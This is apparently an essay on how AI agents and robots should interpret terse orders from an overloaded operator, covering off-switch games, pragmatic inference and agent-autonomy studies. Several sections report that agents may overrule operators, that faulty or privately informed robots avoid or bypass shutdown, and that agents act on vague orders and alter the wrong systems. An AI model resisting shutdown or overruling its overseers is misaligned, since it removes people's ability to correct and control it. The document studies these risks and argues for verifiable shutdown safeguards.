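Pooling also spreads any fault in the model. If the robots have no feature for trucks, pooling makes all 20 confident by mid-morning that storage is better. When the operator then orders the group to the dock, they all overrule her and lose 600 units. Robots that learned separately would also lack the feature, but on the first day many of them would have seen too few orders to overrule her.

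A changing workload is also a problem for the maximum-likelihood robot, which can ignore the operator's error rate only while that rate stays the same. If she errs in 10% of her orders on a quiet morning and 30% on a busy afternoon, each morning order should count about two and a half times as much as an afternoon one, but a robot that follows the majority of her orders counts them equally.

### The off-switch game

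*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can check with the human before it acts. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the human. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose a robot is 90% sure that the goods belong in storage. Acting at once is worth 6 units on average, as before. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, she stops it in the bad cases, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 units on average. In general, waiting for a perfectly rational human is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, because the human's use of it gives the robot information.

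The robot has to be uncertain for this to work, but not as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with too little confidence in its estimates is easy to correct but not very useful.

The robot also has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. If the human in the storage example decides wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 12*e*, and the robot does better by acting without her if *e* is above 25%.

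Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, derive a similar threshold for a noisily rational human. If the robot's uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it defers only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

The storage example has a mean of 6 and a variance of 144. If the distribution were normal with the same mean and variance, the robot would defer when β is at most 12.

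By this logic, agents defer less to an overloaded operator than to an attentive one, just when she is least likely to notice what they are doing. If she approves everything without reading it, waiting and acting are both worth 6 units, so any delay makes waiting the worse choice. Acting without waiting is fine if the robot is right 90% of the time, but she isn't checking whether it is.

Some of the game's other assumptions also don't fit a busy operator well. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that people make more mistakes when they have to check longer plans, and that when feedback takes effort, a robot will sometimes not ask for it. In a game with many rounds, a robot may ignore an order to shut down because it could still find a better action to propose. Letting the human reply "wait" as well as "shut down" fixes this. These failures are fairly mild, since the robots usually pause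 or act cautiously and are unlikely to do what the human has just refused.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that a robot with private information should sometimes avoid shutdown even when the human it assists is perfectly rational. This result is relevant to an operator with 50 agents, who sees very little of what each agent sees.

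Agents can also affect each other's reasons to defer. Agrawal and colleagues prove that if each agent defers when alone, the group does too, provided that the values of their actions simply add up, as they might for robots clearing separate aisles. In one example where the values don't add up, a robot defers if the expected value of its action is at most 0.5. Its own action is worth 0.4, so it waits when alone. But if another robot is going to act and the combination is worth an extra 0.15, the value rises to 0.55 and the first robot stops waiting. Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found cases with two robots where one preferred supervision more as the human became less rational. The usual rule that less rational humans get less deference may therefore not hold in a group.

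### When a faulty agent stops deferring

Carey objects that all this deference depends on the robot having a correct model, so it may vanish in a malfunction, which is when people most need an off switch. In his example, a risky action is worth 2 to the human half the time and −50 the other half, while a safe action is always worth 1. Because of a programming error, one robot in ten gets a sign wrong and calculates +54 instead of −50. A faulty robot prefers the risky action either way, so no order from the human, including an order to shut down, can change its choice. The error causes a loss of 50 in 5% of games, an average of 2.5 per game. The human can gain at most 2 in any game, so she would be better off without the robot.

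The theorems about obedience and the off switch assume that the robot draws the right conclusions from the operator's orders. The faulty robot never does, however many orders it gets, so the theorems don't protect her.

If designers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, she can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This raises her average result to 0.9. But a faulty robot may bypass the point where it would receive the command. Carey therefore argues for a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the rest of the system has no incentive to remove, even if much of the rest is faulty. Similarly, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives safety objectives strict priority over the task, so that no expected task reward can outweigh them.

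Without such safeguards, deference depends on strong assumptions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an agent of this kind respects shutdown under four conditions. Two of them are that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows whatever the human has observed. The first fails when an operator in a hurry stops the wrong robot, and the second fails when the operator has just heard about the truck by phone and the agent hasn't.

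A robot can also be impossible to correct even when its program has no errors. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a human and a robot are building with blocks and each have one left to place. The human wants both at the side, but the robot is more than two-thirds sure that she wants one at the side and one on top. Wherever she puts her block, the robot puts its own in the other position and builds the wrong shape, because it interprets her move as if she were working alone. If the robot instead treats her move as a signal to a partner, it infers from a block at the side that she wants both there, and it builds the right shape.

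A busy operator may not be signalling anything, though. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that mistaking an ordinary human for one who is trying to teach is worse than the reverse. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that treating actions as signals makes a robot more responsive to the human even if its model of her is wrong. If the operator is often interrupted, it might be simpler to add an order that robots may not override, such as a mandatory "dock" command.

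### Predictability

Even if inference does better on average, an operator who isn't watching may prefer agents that do exactly what she told them, because she plans the rest of the warehouse around where she sent them. If a literal robot ends up in the wrong place, she can look for the reason in her own order. An inferring robot's behavior depends on everything it has learned so far, so the same order may have different results on Monday and Friday. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots also disobeyed more as they learned more. An operator might see almost no overrides in the first week and stop checking before most of them happen.

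Some evidence suggests that inference makes language models less predictable too. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), models followed building instructions that sometimes left out details. They filled the gaps from context, and they still favored contextual readings with a speaker who meant everything literally. After frequent errors with that speaker, they also began to take some noisy actions, as some people do. Noise is harder for an operator to plan around than a consistent bias.

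But literal obedience is not very predictable either when an order leaves out something important. If a robot is told to move the contents of aisle 7 but not where to take them, it follows a default setting that the operator may never have seen. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang et al., 2026) notes that instructions in ordinary language often omit critical preconditions and constraints, so a robot that follows them literally can do something unsafe. An operator who forgot to mention the reversing truck won't expect her robots to drive behind it. In the simulation by Kuzmenko and Shvai, a robot that obeyed every command caused harm on 70.2% of the risky ones, though this figure mostly reflects how dangerous the designers made the commands.

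The operator needs to predict the result, and literal obedience helps her do that only as far as her words determine it. If she has named a destination, a robot should go elsewhere only for a very good reason. But "Clear aisle 7" doesn't fully determine the result, so she can't predict it from literal obedience alone.

An order to stop leaves almost nothing to infer, so the case for literal obedience is much stronger there. Carey's example is a good reason to build in that obedience separately. Designers still have to decide whose orders the agent should obey. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, including malicious ones. It says that designing agents that defer to the right people and still resist misuse is an unsolved problem. For a forklift, the answer may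 be to stop for anyone, since stopping for a stranger usually delays work by only a few minutes.

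## What a short order does and does not tell an agent

The order "Clear aisle 7" doesn't include a destination, but the omission is still evidence of where the operator wants the goods. If she normally adds "to the dock" when she wants goods there, the short order suggests that she wants them in storage. The omission is very weak evidence if she typed the order while dealing with a robot stuck in a doorway.

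### Grice's maxims

People often draw conclusions from what others leave unsaid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example in which Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies, "I have to work." Alan understands that she isn't going, though she hasn't said so. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this an *implicature*, something a speaker means by saying something else. He explained it by assuming that speakers cooperate and follow four maxims: they are truthful (quality), as informative as required (quantity), relevant (relation), and clear and brief (manner). Barb's reply is relevant only if work keeps her from the party, so Alan concludes that it does.

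The maxim of quantity matters most for short orders. "Some athletes smoke" usually implies that not all do, because a speaker who knew they all smoked would have said so. By the same reasoning, an operator who wanted the goods at the dock would have said "to the dock", so she must want them in storage.

The same argument supports the opposite conclusion equally well. An operator who wanted the goods in storage could have said "to storage", so she must want them at the dock. Critics of Grice call this the symmetry problem. A speaker could always have said many things that are more informative, and Grice's maxims don't determine which of them she meant to rule out.

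The linguist Laurence Horn replaced most of the maxims with two principles that often conflict: say as much as you can, and say no more than you must. "He entered a house" suggests that the house wasn't his own, because the speaker would have mentioned it. "He broke a finger" suggests that the finger was his own, because that is too ordinary to mention. "Clear aisle 7" could follow either principle. If goods usually go to storage, she would mention the dock if she meant it. If nearly everything goes to the dock, she would leave it out. The robot has to know where goods usually go in this warehouse before it can interpret the omission.

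She may also not have decided yet. In one of Grice's examples, someone who asks where a friend lives gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France" and concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town. A robot that considers only storage and the dock would miss the possibility that she is undecided.

### The Rational Speech Acts model

The Rational Speech Acts model turns Grice's idea into probabilities. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, build it up in three steps. It starts with a literal listener, who rules out only the meanings that the words contradict:

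L₀(s | u) ∝ P(s) · ⟦u⟧(s)

Here s is a possible meaning, u is what the speaker says, P(s) is how likely the meaning was beforehand, and ⟦u⟧(s) is 1 if the words fit the meaning and 0 if they don't. Next comes a speaker who chooses her words with that listener in mind:

S₁(u | s) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(s | u) − C(u)])

She prefers words that make the listener confident of the right meaning, but she also considers C(u), the cost of saying them. The higher α is, the more reliably she picks the best option. Finally, the pragmatic listener works backwards from the speaker's choice:

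L₁(s | u) ∝ P(s) · S₁(u | s)

Suppose the speaker wants to pick out one of three objects: a blue square, a blue circle or a green square. She may use only one word. If she says "blue", a literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. A pragmatic listener reasons that she would probably have said "circle" if she had meant the circle, since that word fits nothing else. With α = 1 and no costs, he gives the blue square a probability of 60%.

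The inference depends on "circle" being as easy to say as "blue". If "circle" took more effort, she would sometimes say "blue" even when she meant the circle, so hearing "blue" would be weaker evidence against the circle. In general, the more effort it takes to say something, the less a listener can conclude from the speaker not saying it.

### The attentive operator and the hurried one

Suppose storage (reading A) and the dock (reading B) start out equally likely in the warehouse. An operator who means A says only "Clear aisle 7". An operator who means B adds "to the dock" with probability *q*.

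The model shows how *q* depends on cost. After the short order, a literal listener gives B a probability of 50%, and after the longer one, 100%. With α = 2, and counting only the cost of the extra words, this gives

q = e^(−2C) / (e^(−2C) + 1/4)

If the extra words take no effort, *q* is 0.8. An effort of 0.14 lowers *q* to 0.75, and an effort of 1.24 lowers it to 0.25. At about 0.69, the effort cancels the benefit of being clear, and she adds the words half the time.

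"To the dock" takes the same number of keystrokes on a busy day as on a quiet one, but the operator's time is worth more when other robots are waiting. A version of the model in *From partners to populations* (2021) represents this more directly, with a separate weight for how much the speaker cares about saving effort compared with being understood.

Now take 200 occasions, 100 with each meaning. An attentive operator (*q* = 0.75) gives the short order all 100 times she means storage and 25 times when she means the dock. Of her 125 short orders, 100 mean storage, or 80%. A hurried operator (*q* = 0.25) gives the short order 75 times when she means the dock, so only 100 of her 175 short orders mean storage, or 57%. The general formula is

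P(A | short order) = 1/(2 − q)

Since acting pays only above 75%, a robot should act on the short order only if *q* is above 2/3.

| Operator | *q* | Probability of storage | Value of acting, per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 0.75 | 80% | +2 |
| Equally likely to be attentive or hurried | 0.50 | 67% | −3.3 |
| Hurried | 0.25 | 57% | −7.1 |

The same order therefore justifies acting when it comes from one operator but not when it comes from the other. If designers estimate *q* by watching someone direct a single robot and then give her 20, the robots will be 80% sure when they should be 57% sure. Each will expect to gain 2 units but will lose about 7 on average, so together they will lose about 143.

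A robot can estimate how busy its operator is from the number of agents waiting for her, or from how often she adds details. The attentive operator would give eight short orders in a row about 2% of the time, and the hurried one about 34% of the time. The estimate helps the robot judge how much to infer when she leaves out a detail, but not where she wants the goods.

People make a similar adjustment. In *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, participants who heard a speaker use adjectives such as "tall" uninformatively became less likely to infer that the adjective was meant to pick out one of two similar objects, even when nobody had warned them about the speaker. Pogue, Kurumada and Tanenhaus (2016), in *Talker-Specific Generalization of Pragmatic Inferences*, also found that listeners adjust to how much a particular speaker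 tends to say.

The 80% figure also depends on storage being the default destination, the one the operator doesn't need to name. If she named storage as often as she named the dock, the short order would leave the odds at 50%, however attentive she was. This is the symmetry problem again, which the formula doesn't solve. Someone has to tell the robots what the default is, or they have to learn it from earlier orders.

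### Short because shared, or short because busy

An order can also be short because its recipient already knows the rest. *Evidence of Audience Design in Amnesia* reviews research finding that people use shorter and simpler descriptions with listeners who share their knowledge. An experienced operator who knows that her robots can read the truck schedule may therefore leave out "to the dock".

Suppose the schedule alone makes the dock 95% likely, and the operator names the dock only a quarter of the time when she means it. After the short order, the dock is still 93% likely, so the robots should go there. Now suppose the schedule is empty and a distracted operator names the dock just as rarely. After the same order, storage is 57% likely, and the robots should not act. Both operators leave out the dock equally often, but only the first leaves out something the robots can look up on the schedule.

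However, the operator may be wrong about what her agents can look up. *When do speakers take into account common ground?* (Keysar and Horton, 1996) found that speakers plan their words without considering shared knowledge, and seem to check them against it afterwards. In the test, as the University of Edinburgh's *Common Ground* explains, a speaker describes a triangle and can also see a smaller one, which is sometimes hidden from the listener. "The big triangle" makes sense only if the listener can see both. Speakers allowed for this when they had unlimited time, but not under time pressure.

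On this view, the check takes effort and extra planning time (Vanlangendonck, 2013), and a busy operator has little of either to spare. Reminding her to consider what the robots can see may not help much. In the *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* experiments, speakers still planned from their own viewpoint even after the researchers drew their attention to the listener's. Those speakers gave simple descriptions to human listeners, and their typical mistake was to mention something only they could see. An operator who leaves out something only she knows makes a different mistake, but probably for the same reason.

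### Goals written for other situations

So far, the operator has known about both destinations and chosen how much to say. She may also leave something out because it never occurred to her. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem for goals that designers write in advance as a reward function, a formula that scores what a robot does.

In one example, Alice designs a robot to reach a target quickly, and prefers that it drive on dirt instead of grass. She writes a reward formula for these goals and tests the robot where there is only dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava, which the formula doesn't penalise. If it follows the formula literally, it drives straight through the lava.

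*Inverse reward design* treats the stated goal as evidence of the true one, and ties that evidence to the situations the designer had in mind:

P(stated goal | true goal) ∝ exp(β · V)

V is how well the robot would achieve the true goal by pursuing the stated goal in those situations. A higher β means a more careful designer. The robot then infers the true goal from the stated one, as the pragmatic listener does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make this comparison, with the designer as the speaker.

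Alice's test area had no lava, so she would have written the same formula whether she hated lava or didn't mind it. The robot therefore can't infer her preference from the fact that she left lava out. A robot can infer something from an order that leaves out the dock if the operator was thinking about destinations when she gave it. Before a robot infers anything from an omission, it needs some idea of whether the operator had the matter in mind.

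Uncertainty about what Alice thinks of lava won't keep the robot out of it unless the robot also plans cautiously. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had the robot sample possible true goals and choose the route with the least bad worst case across that sample. Suppose a direct route loses 4 points and crosses one unfamiliar patch, which is equally likely to be worth +10, 0 or −5. A detour loses 8 points. The direct route is better on average, at −2.3 points, but its worst case is −9, so the cautious robot takes the detour.

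In simulation, robots that reasoned this way avoided lava far more reliably than literal ones, even when they had no lava detector and saw the terrain only as 50 raw sensor values. The method worked less well when the software first classified every patch as dirt, grass or target, because it could then mistake lava for a target. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose software classifies everything on the floor as "goods" may not notice that its operator never considered the cleaning cart in aisle 7.

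Caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good, such as a giant pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The worst case also depends on what the robot compares it with. If staying put always counts as zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay put. A busy operator could then have 20 stationary robots whenever an aisle contains something new.

### How well language models fill gaps

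Language models don't usually calculate these probabilities explicitly, but they have learned a lot about what people tend to want. Several experiments since 2025 have removed information from prompts and measured how well models fill it in.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, which were explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated ten of the 20 requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the output also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The figure was 70.7% for requirements about format, such as starting with a summary, and 22.9% for conditional requirements, such as warning about the weather where it matters.

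The models did best on what nearly everyone wants, which training can teach. They did worse on things that matter only in certain circumstances. Many warehouse rules are like this, such as keeping out of the dock while a truck is reversing.

Guesses also sometimes got worse when a newer version of a model replaced an older one. Performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. An operator who had learned what she could leave out would have to learn it again. Writing everything down didn't fully solve the problem, because the models followed each requirement less reliably as prompts got longer, with drops of up to 19%. These models were from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably handle long prompts much better. The difference between common and conditional requirements seems more likely to persist, because an agent can't learn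 the rules of one particular warehouse from general training.

Newer models still have trouble when an order leaves out something essential. In October 2026, Huang and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools). They wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks and ran every combination three times, for 20,160 runs. The table shows the percentages of runs that finished the intended task, that kept to its rules, and that did both.

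| What the agent was told | Finished | Kept to the rules | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 |

Some of these figures make the agents look worse than they are. An agent that asked a question got no reply, so a sensible request for the missing goal usually counted as a failure. The zero in the last row reflects rules that nobody had told the agents, so it would be unfair to blame them for all of those violations. But it shows what an operator can expect if she forgets to state a rule. The agents finished the job as often as with full instructions, so she could not tell from a completed task that anything was wrong.

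The two GPT-5.6 models did best with complete instructions, but came fourth and fifth on average across the incomplete versions. An operator who chooses an agent by its score on well-specified tasks may therefore get one that is worse at handling her short orders.

Ji and colleagues tested which kind of gap in an instruction does the most damage. They wrote 2,208 instructions for 69 maintenance tasks on software systems, such as deleting an old branch or restarting a service, and varied only the wording within each task. When the instruction named the exact object and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of runs. With a vague description like "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, and the agent changed a wrong object in 75.1% of runs. Vagueness about the intended action did less harm, lowering the success rate from 50.9% to 29.4%.

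By the warehouse's payoffs, even 67.9% is too low to justify acting, yet the agents acted in 59.5% of runs with the vaguest descriptions. They were almost as willing to act where a mistake would affect shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as where it would stay contained (65.5%). Depending on the setup, agents crossed some boundary in 55.8–67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27.0–46.3% of all runs. Several of the models were small, and all of them ran without a confirmation step, so these figures are not accident rates for supervised agents.

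With research agents, a wrong guess can be hard to see in the result. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* first examined what three junior researchers left out of their questions over two weeks. In 176 cases, the final version of a question included something the first had lacked: limits such as a period or place in 45% of these cases, precise terms in 37%, and preferences about the answer in 33%. The study then removed the same kinds of detail from benchmark questions, for example by replacing "non-aspirin NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and gave three agents both the original and the altered questions.

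The answers to the trimmed questions covered less of what the original questions asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before. Checking the sources would therefore not show a user that a report had answered a different question. Fewer of the agents' search terms came from the user's question, and more came from neither the question nor anything the agent had read. This suggests that the agents were falling back on what they had learned in training, which may reflect what a typical user wants.

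Stating an assumption didn't reliably help. In three of the four conditions, answers that stated one lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. Agents may notice larger gaps more often, so this doesn't show that stating the assumption made the answers worse. A stated assumption still gives a busy operator something quick to check.

### Do experts get more from fewer words?

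If experienced operators know what they can safely leave out, their short orders might work better than a novice's long ones. Some figures from Anthropic's June 2026 study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions seem to support this. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert.

But the study doesn't report how long the prompts were. An expert who gets 12 actions from one prompt may have written one line or a full page. The study's example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but tells Claude exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts. That prompt could easily be longer than a novice's.

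The expertise rating also partly measures the prompts. Claude read each transcript and judged the user's expertise from how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or Claude tended to correct them. If precise instructions let an agent work for longer, sessions with precise instructions will score higher on both expertise and actions per prompt. The result is then evidence about precision more than brevity, since precise instructions are often longer.

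The difference between novices and experts is also much smaller after adjustment for the type and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family. Each step up the five-point expertise scale is then associated with 9% more actions per prompt, which compounds to about 41% over the four steps from novice to expert. In the raw figures, experts get 2.4 times as many actions per prompt as novices.

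More actions aren't necessarily better either, since an agent that misunderstands its task can take many of them. The study measured success separately, and by its strictest standard, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Here too, the rating may partly reflect how the session went, because a user whose session goes badly may be corrected more often and so look less expert.

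The study is reasonable evidence that people who understand a task get more out of an agent, and it fits Ji and colleagues' finding that naming the exact object matters most. To show that shorter prompts work better, Anthropic would have to compare short and long prompts from equally knowledgeable people on similar tasks.

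## Asking, guessing or waiting when the operator is busy

In the tests by Ji and colleagues, agents often acted on vague descriptions like "the old one", and when they did, they usually changed the wrong object. An agent could instead ask or do nothing. But a question takes the operator's attention away from her other agents, and doing nothing may have drawbacks too. An agent can weigh these options if it can estimate how likely its guess is to be right.

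### How sure an agent should be

Suppose the right action gains G units, the wrong one loses L, and the agent's reading of the order has probability p of being right. Acting is then worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. If waiting is worth 0, the agent should act only if

p > L/(G + L)

For the warehouse, this gives the familiar 30/40, or 75%. If a mistake cost 990 units instead of 30, the threshold would be 99%.

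The operator's workload doesn't appear in this formula, so it matters only if it makes the robots lose more by waiting. If a robot loses c units by waiting, the threshold falls to (L − c)/(G + L), so losing 4 units lowers it from 75% to 65%. A hurried operator's short order left the robots 57% sure of storage. Acting on that would make sense only if each robot would lose more than about 7 units by waiting.

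The formula also assumes that the agent's confidence is accurate. A robot that is 80% sure expects to gain 2 units by acting. If robots with that confidence are right only 70% of the time, they lose 2 units on average by acting, so waiting would have been better.

### What an answer is worth

The attentive operator's short order leaves each robot 80% sure that she means storage. A guess is then worth 2 units per robot. If she answers a question correctly, the robot gains 10 units whichever destination she names, 8 more than a guess is worth.

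An answer adds 40(1 − p) units when the robot would otherwise have acted. When p is below 75%, the robot would otherwise have waited, and the answer adds 10 units, the most it can add to one robot's work.

The agent has to weigh the benefit of asking against what is lost elsewhere while the operator answers. Suppose an answer takes her 3 minutes, and four other agents are stuck, each losing 1 unit a minute while they wait. The total loss is 12 units, so no agent gains by asking only for itself, however unsure it is. If only one other agent is stuck, the loss is 3 units, and an agent that is 80% sure should ask.

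| Robot's confidence | One other agent stuck (price 3) | Four others stuck (price 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 75% | Ask | Wait |
| 75% to 92.5% | Ask | Act |
| Above 92.5% | Act | Act |

Agents should therefore guess more often when the operator is busy, but only if they are already above the threshold for acting. If an agent is below that threshold and would have asked a less busy operator, it should wait instead of asking.

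### One question for 20 robots

An answer takes the same amount of the operator's attention however many robots use it. If all 20 robots have the same doubt, they can ask the operator a single *pooled question*. The answer adds 8 units for each robot, or 160 in total, and still takes 12 units of attention.

| What the 20 robots do | Value of their work | Attention | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
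| Guess | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Ask separately | 200 | 240 | −40 |
| Ask one pooled question | 200 | 12 | 188 |

Asking the operator 20 separate questions is worse than asking none, even though every answer is correct. A single question whose answer all the robots share is worth asking with as few as two robots. With 20, it is worth asking unless the robots are more than 98.5% sure, so a large group should ask in cases where a single robot should just act.

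All of this assumes that the robots are unsure about the same thing and that one answer is right for all of them. Suppose five of the 20 are handling frozen food, which can't go to ordinary storage. If the operator answers "storage" without knowing this, the other 15 robots gain 150 units in total and these five lose 150, for a net gain of zero. Asking one question for each kind of goods would use up 24 units but leave a net gain of 176.

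The software that groups the agents' questions therefore has to compare what each agent is unsure about. Grouping questions by time, as the tool from Fortin's company does, isn't enough, because thirty questions from the same minute may need thirty different answers.

The operator must also answer pooled questions carefully. If she answers wrongly with probability e, each robot that follows her gets 10 − 40e units on average. At 80% confidence, the pooled question beats guessing only if she is wrong less than 18.5% of the time. That should be easy if she has read the question, but it is harder when she has only 18 seconds per request.

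### Working while the question is open

Suppose the answer takes 5 minutes instead of arriving at once, and each idle robot loses 1 unit a minute, like the stuck agents above. The 20 robots lose 100 units while they wait, so the pooled question adds 48 units instead of 148. If the robots expect to wait more than about seven minutes for an answer, they should guess.

The time the robots have already lost shouldn't affect their decision. After seven minutes without an answer, they should guess only if they expect to wait about another seven. If the operator has just opened the question, the robots should keep waiting.

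The robots can often avoid the delay by starting with work that both readings of the instruction require. Whether the goods are going to storage or to the dock, the robots have to take them off the shelves and stack them on pallets. If this takes five minutes and they send their question when they start, they lose no time when the answer takes five minutes to arrive. If they ask only when they reach the end of the aisle with a full load, they have to wait those five minutes.

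A software agent can do the same by writing a change and testing it on a copy before it knows where the operator wants it installed. But the early work has to be harmless under every plausible interpretation, including those the agent hasn't thought of. If the operator wanted aisle 7 clear of people, the robots have emptied its shelves unnecessarily. They could also send one robot ahead to test an interpretation, which puts less at risk.

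### Choosing which robot to help

Pooling doesn't help when the robots have different problems. The operator then has to choose which one to help first, and software can make that choice for her. Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019), in *Scaled Autonomy*, trained software to copy the user's own choices. The user first manages four robots, few enough to watch at the same time, and the software records which one she takes over at each moment. It then looks for a score φ, based on each robot's state, that best explains her choices under this model:

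P(she chooses robot i) = exp(φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(φⱼ)

If three robots score 2, 1 and 0, the operator takes them over about 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. When she moves on to 12 robots, the software scores all of them and switches her to the highest-scoring one.

The model treats each of the user's choices as a comparison between robots. A simpler version learned to distinguish situations where the user had stepped in from those where she hadn't. It could go wrong when two robots needed help at once, because it counted the robot she didn't help as not needing help. In a simulation with an artificial user, the comparison model chose the right robot 79% of the time, and the simpler one 32%.

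Twelve people then tried the method with 12 robots in a video game. The robots did significantly better when the software chose which robot the user controlled than when users chose for themselves. Users also felt more successful with the software choosing, rating themselves 3.9 out of 7 instead of 2.3, but most of that difference disappeared once they had seen their scores. In a pilot version, the software only highlighted a robot and left the choice to the user. People found this confusing and preferred automatic switching.

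The method also infers preferences, but only about where the user wants to spend her time. If it guesses wrong, she loses a few seconds on the wrong robot. The software also learns her bad habits, so if she tends to neglect robots in distant aisles, it will neglect them too.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) instead ranks robots by their own condition and divides them among several human supervisors. At each step, the software gives every robot a priority and sends any free supervisor to the robot with the highest one. The supervisor stays for a minimum time, which prevents constant switching. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help even if a supervisor is free.

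The best of their ranking rules puts robots that have failed and can't continue first, then robots that are unsure what to do, then robots that are likely to fail soon. For an initial period, it ignores the failed robots, because the humans' time is better spent showing a few working robots how to do the task. Hoque and colleagues judge each rule by its return on human effort,

(M/N) × total reward / (1 + total human time)

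where M is the number of humans and N the number of robots. In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the best rule had up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. It also completed more tasks in all three environments.

However, the simulated supervisors were trained programs that, unlike people, always knew the state of every robot and lost no time when they switched between them. In a physical test with four robot arms and two real people, the same rule still ranked first, but only by a small margin.

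Hoque and colleagues suggest that real people made the robots' uncertainty less informative. A person may push a block in either of two equally good ways, which leaves a robot that learns from her unsure which to copy. A warehouse robot may likewise have no idea which pallet its operator would lift first, but an answer would be useless if she doesn't care. Agents should therefore rank their questions by how much an answer would help rather than by how unsure they are.

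In Fleet-DAgger, each human helps one robot at a time, so the system doesn't pool questions. But all the robots run the same control program, which learns from every intervention, so helping one robot eventually helps the others. The priorities are probably the weaker part. *HECTOR* (2026), a later paper on supervising robot fleets, points out that no universal measure reliably predicts whether a robot's plan will stay sound once the robot starts to carry it out.

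### When coding agents stop to ask

Claude Code has no such ranking across a fleet, and each session decides independently when to stop. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined these stops in data from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks.

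| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
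| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

In some of the 32% of interruptions that supplied context or corrections, Claude Code should probably have asked for that information first. Users noticed in time because they were watching. Experienced users rely more on watching and interrupting. They interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, and let Claude Code run without manual approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20%. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is sensible with one agent, but an operator with 20 sessions can watch only one or two of them at a time.

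The study can't show whether Claude Code asks the right questions. Anthropic says Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and Claude itself classified the reasons in the table.

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, where nobody replied to the agents, a complete answer about a missing goal could have raised the success rate by up to 64 percentage points. An answer about a missing constraint could have raised it even more, but an agent is unlikely to ask about a constraint if it has no hint that one exists.

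The simulation by Kuzmenko and Shvai also suggests that asking helps, but they removed the option to ask along with the option to propose an alternative, so the result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from asking.

If an operator can answer only a few questions, it makes sense for agents to save them for actions she can't reverse. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Claude, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, if 50 agents each took 100 actions in a day, 40 of the 5,000 would be irreversible, and an operator could read 40 requests a day with some care.

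Newer software limits interruptions in roughly this way. Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* describes a checking agent in Cursor, a programming tool, that is more lenient when a mistake would do little harm. The checking agent blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and tells the working agent why, so it can look for a safer route without involving the user. About 7% of conversations lead to at least one interruption.

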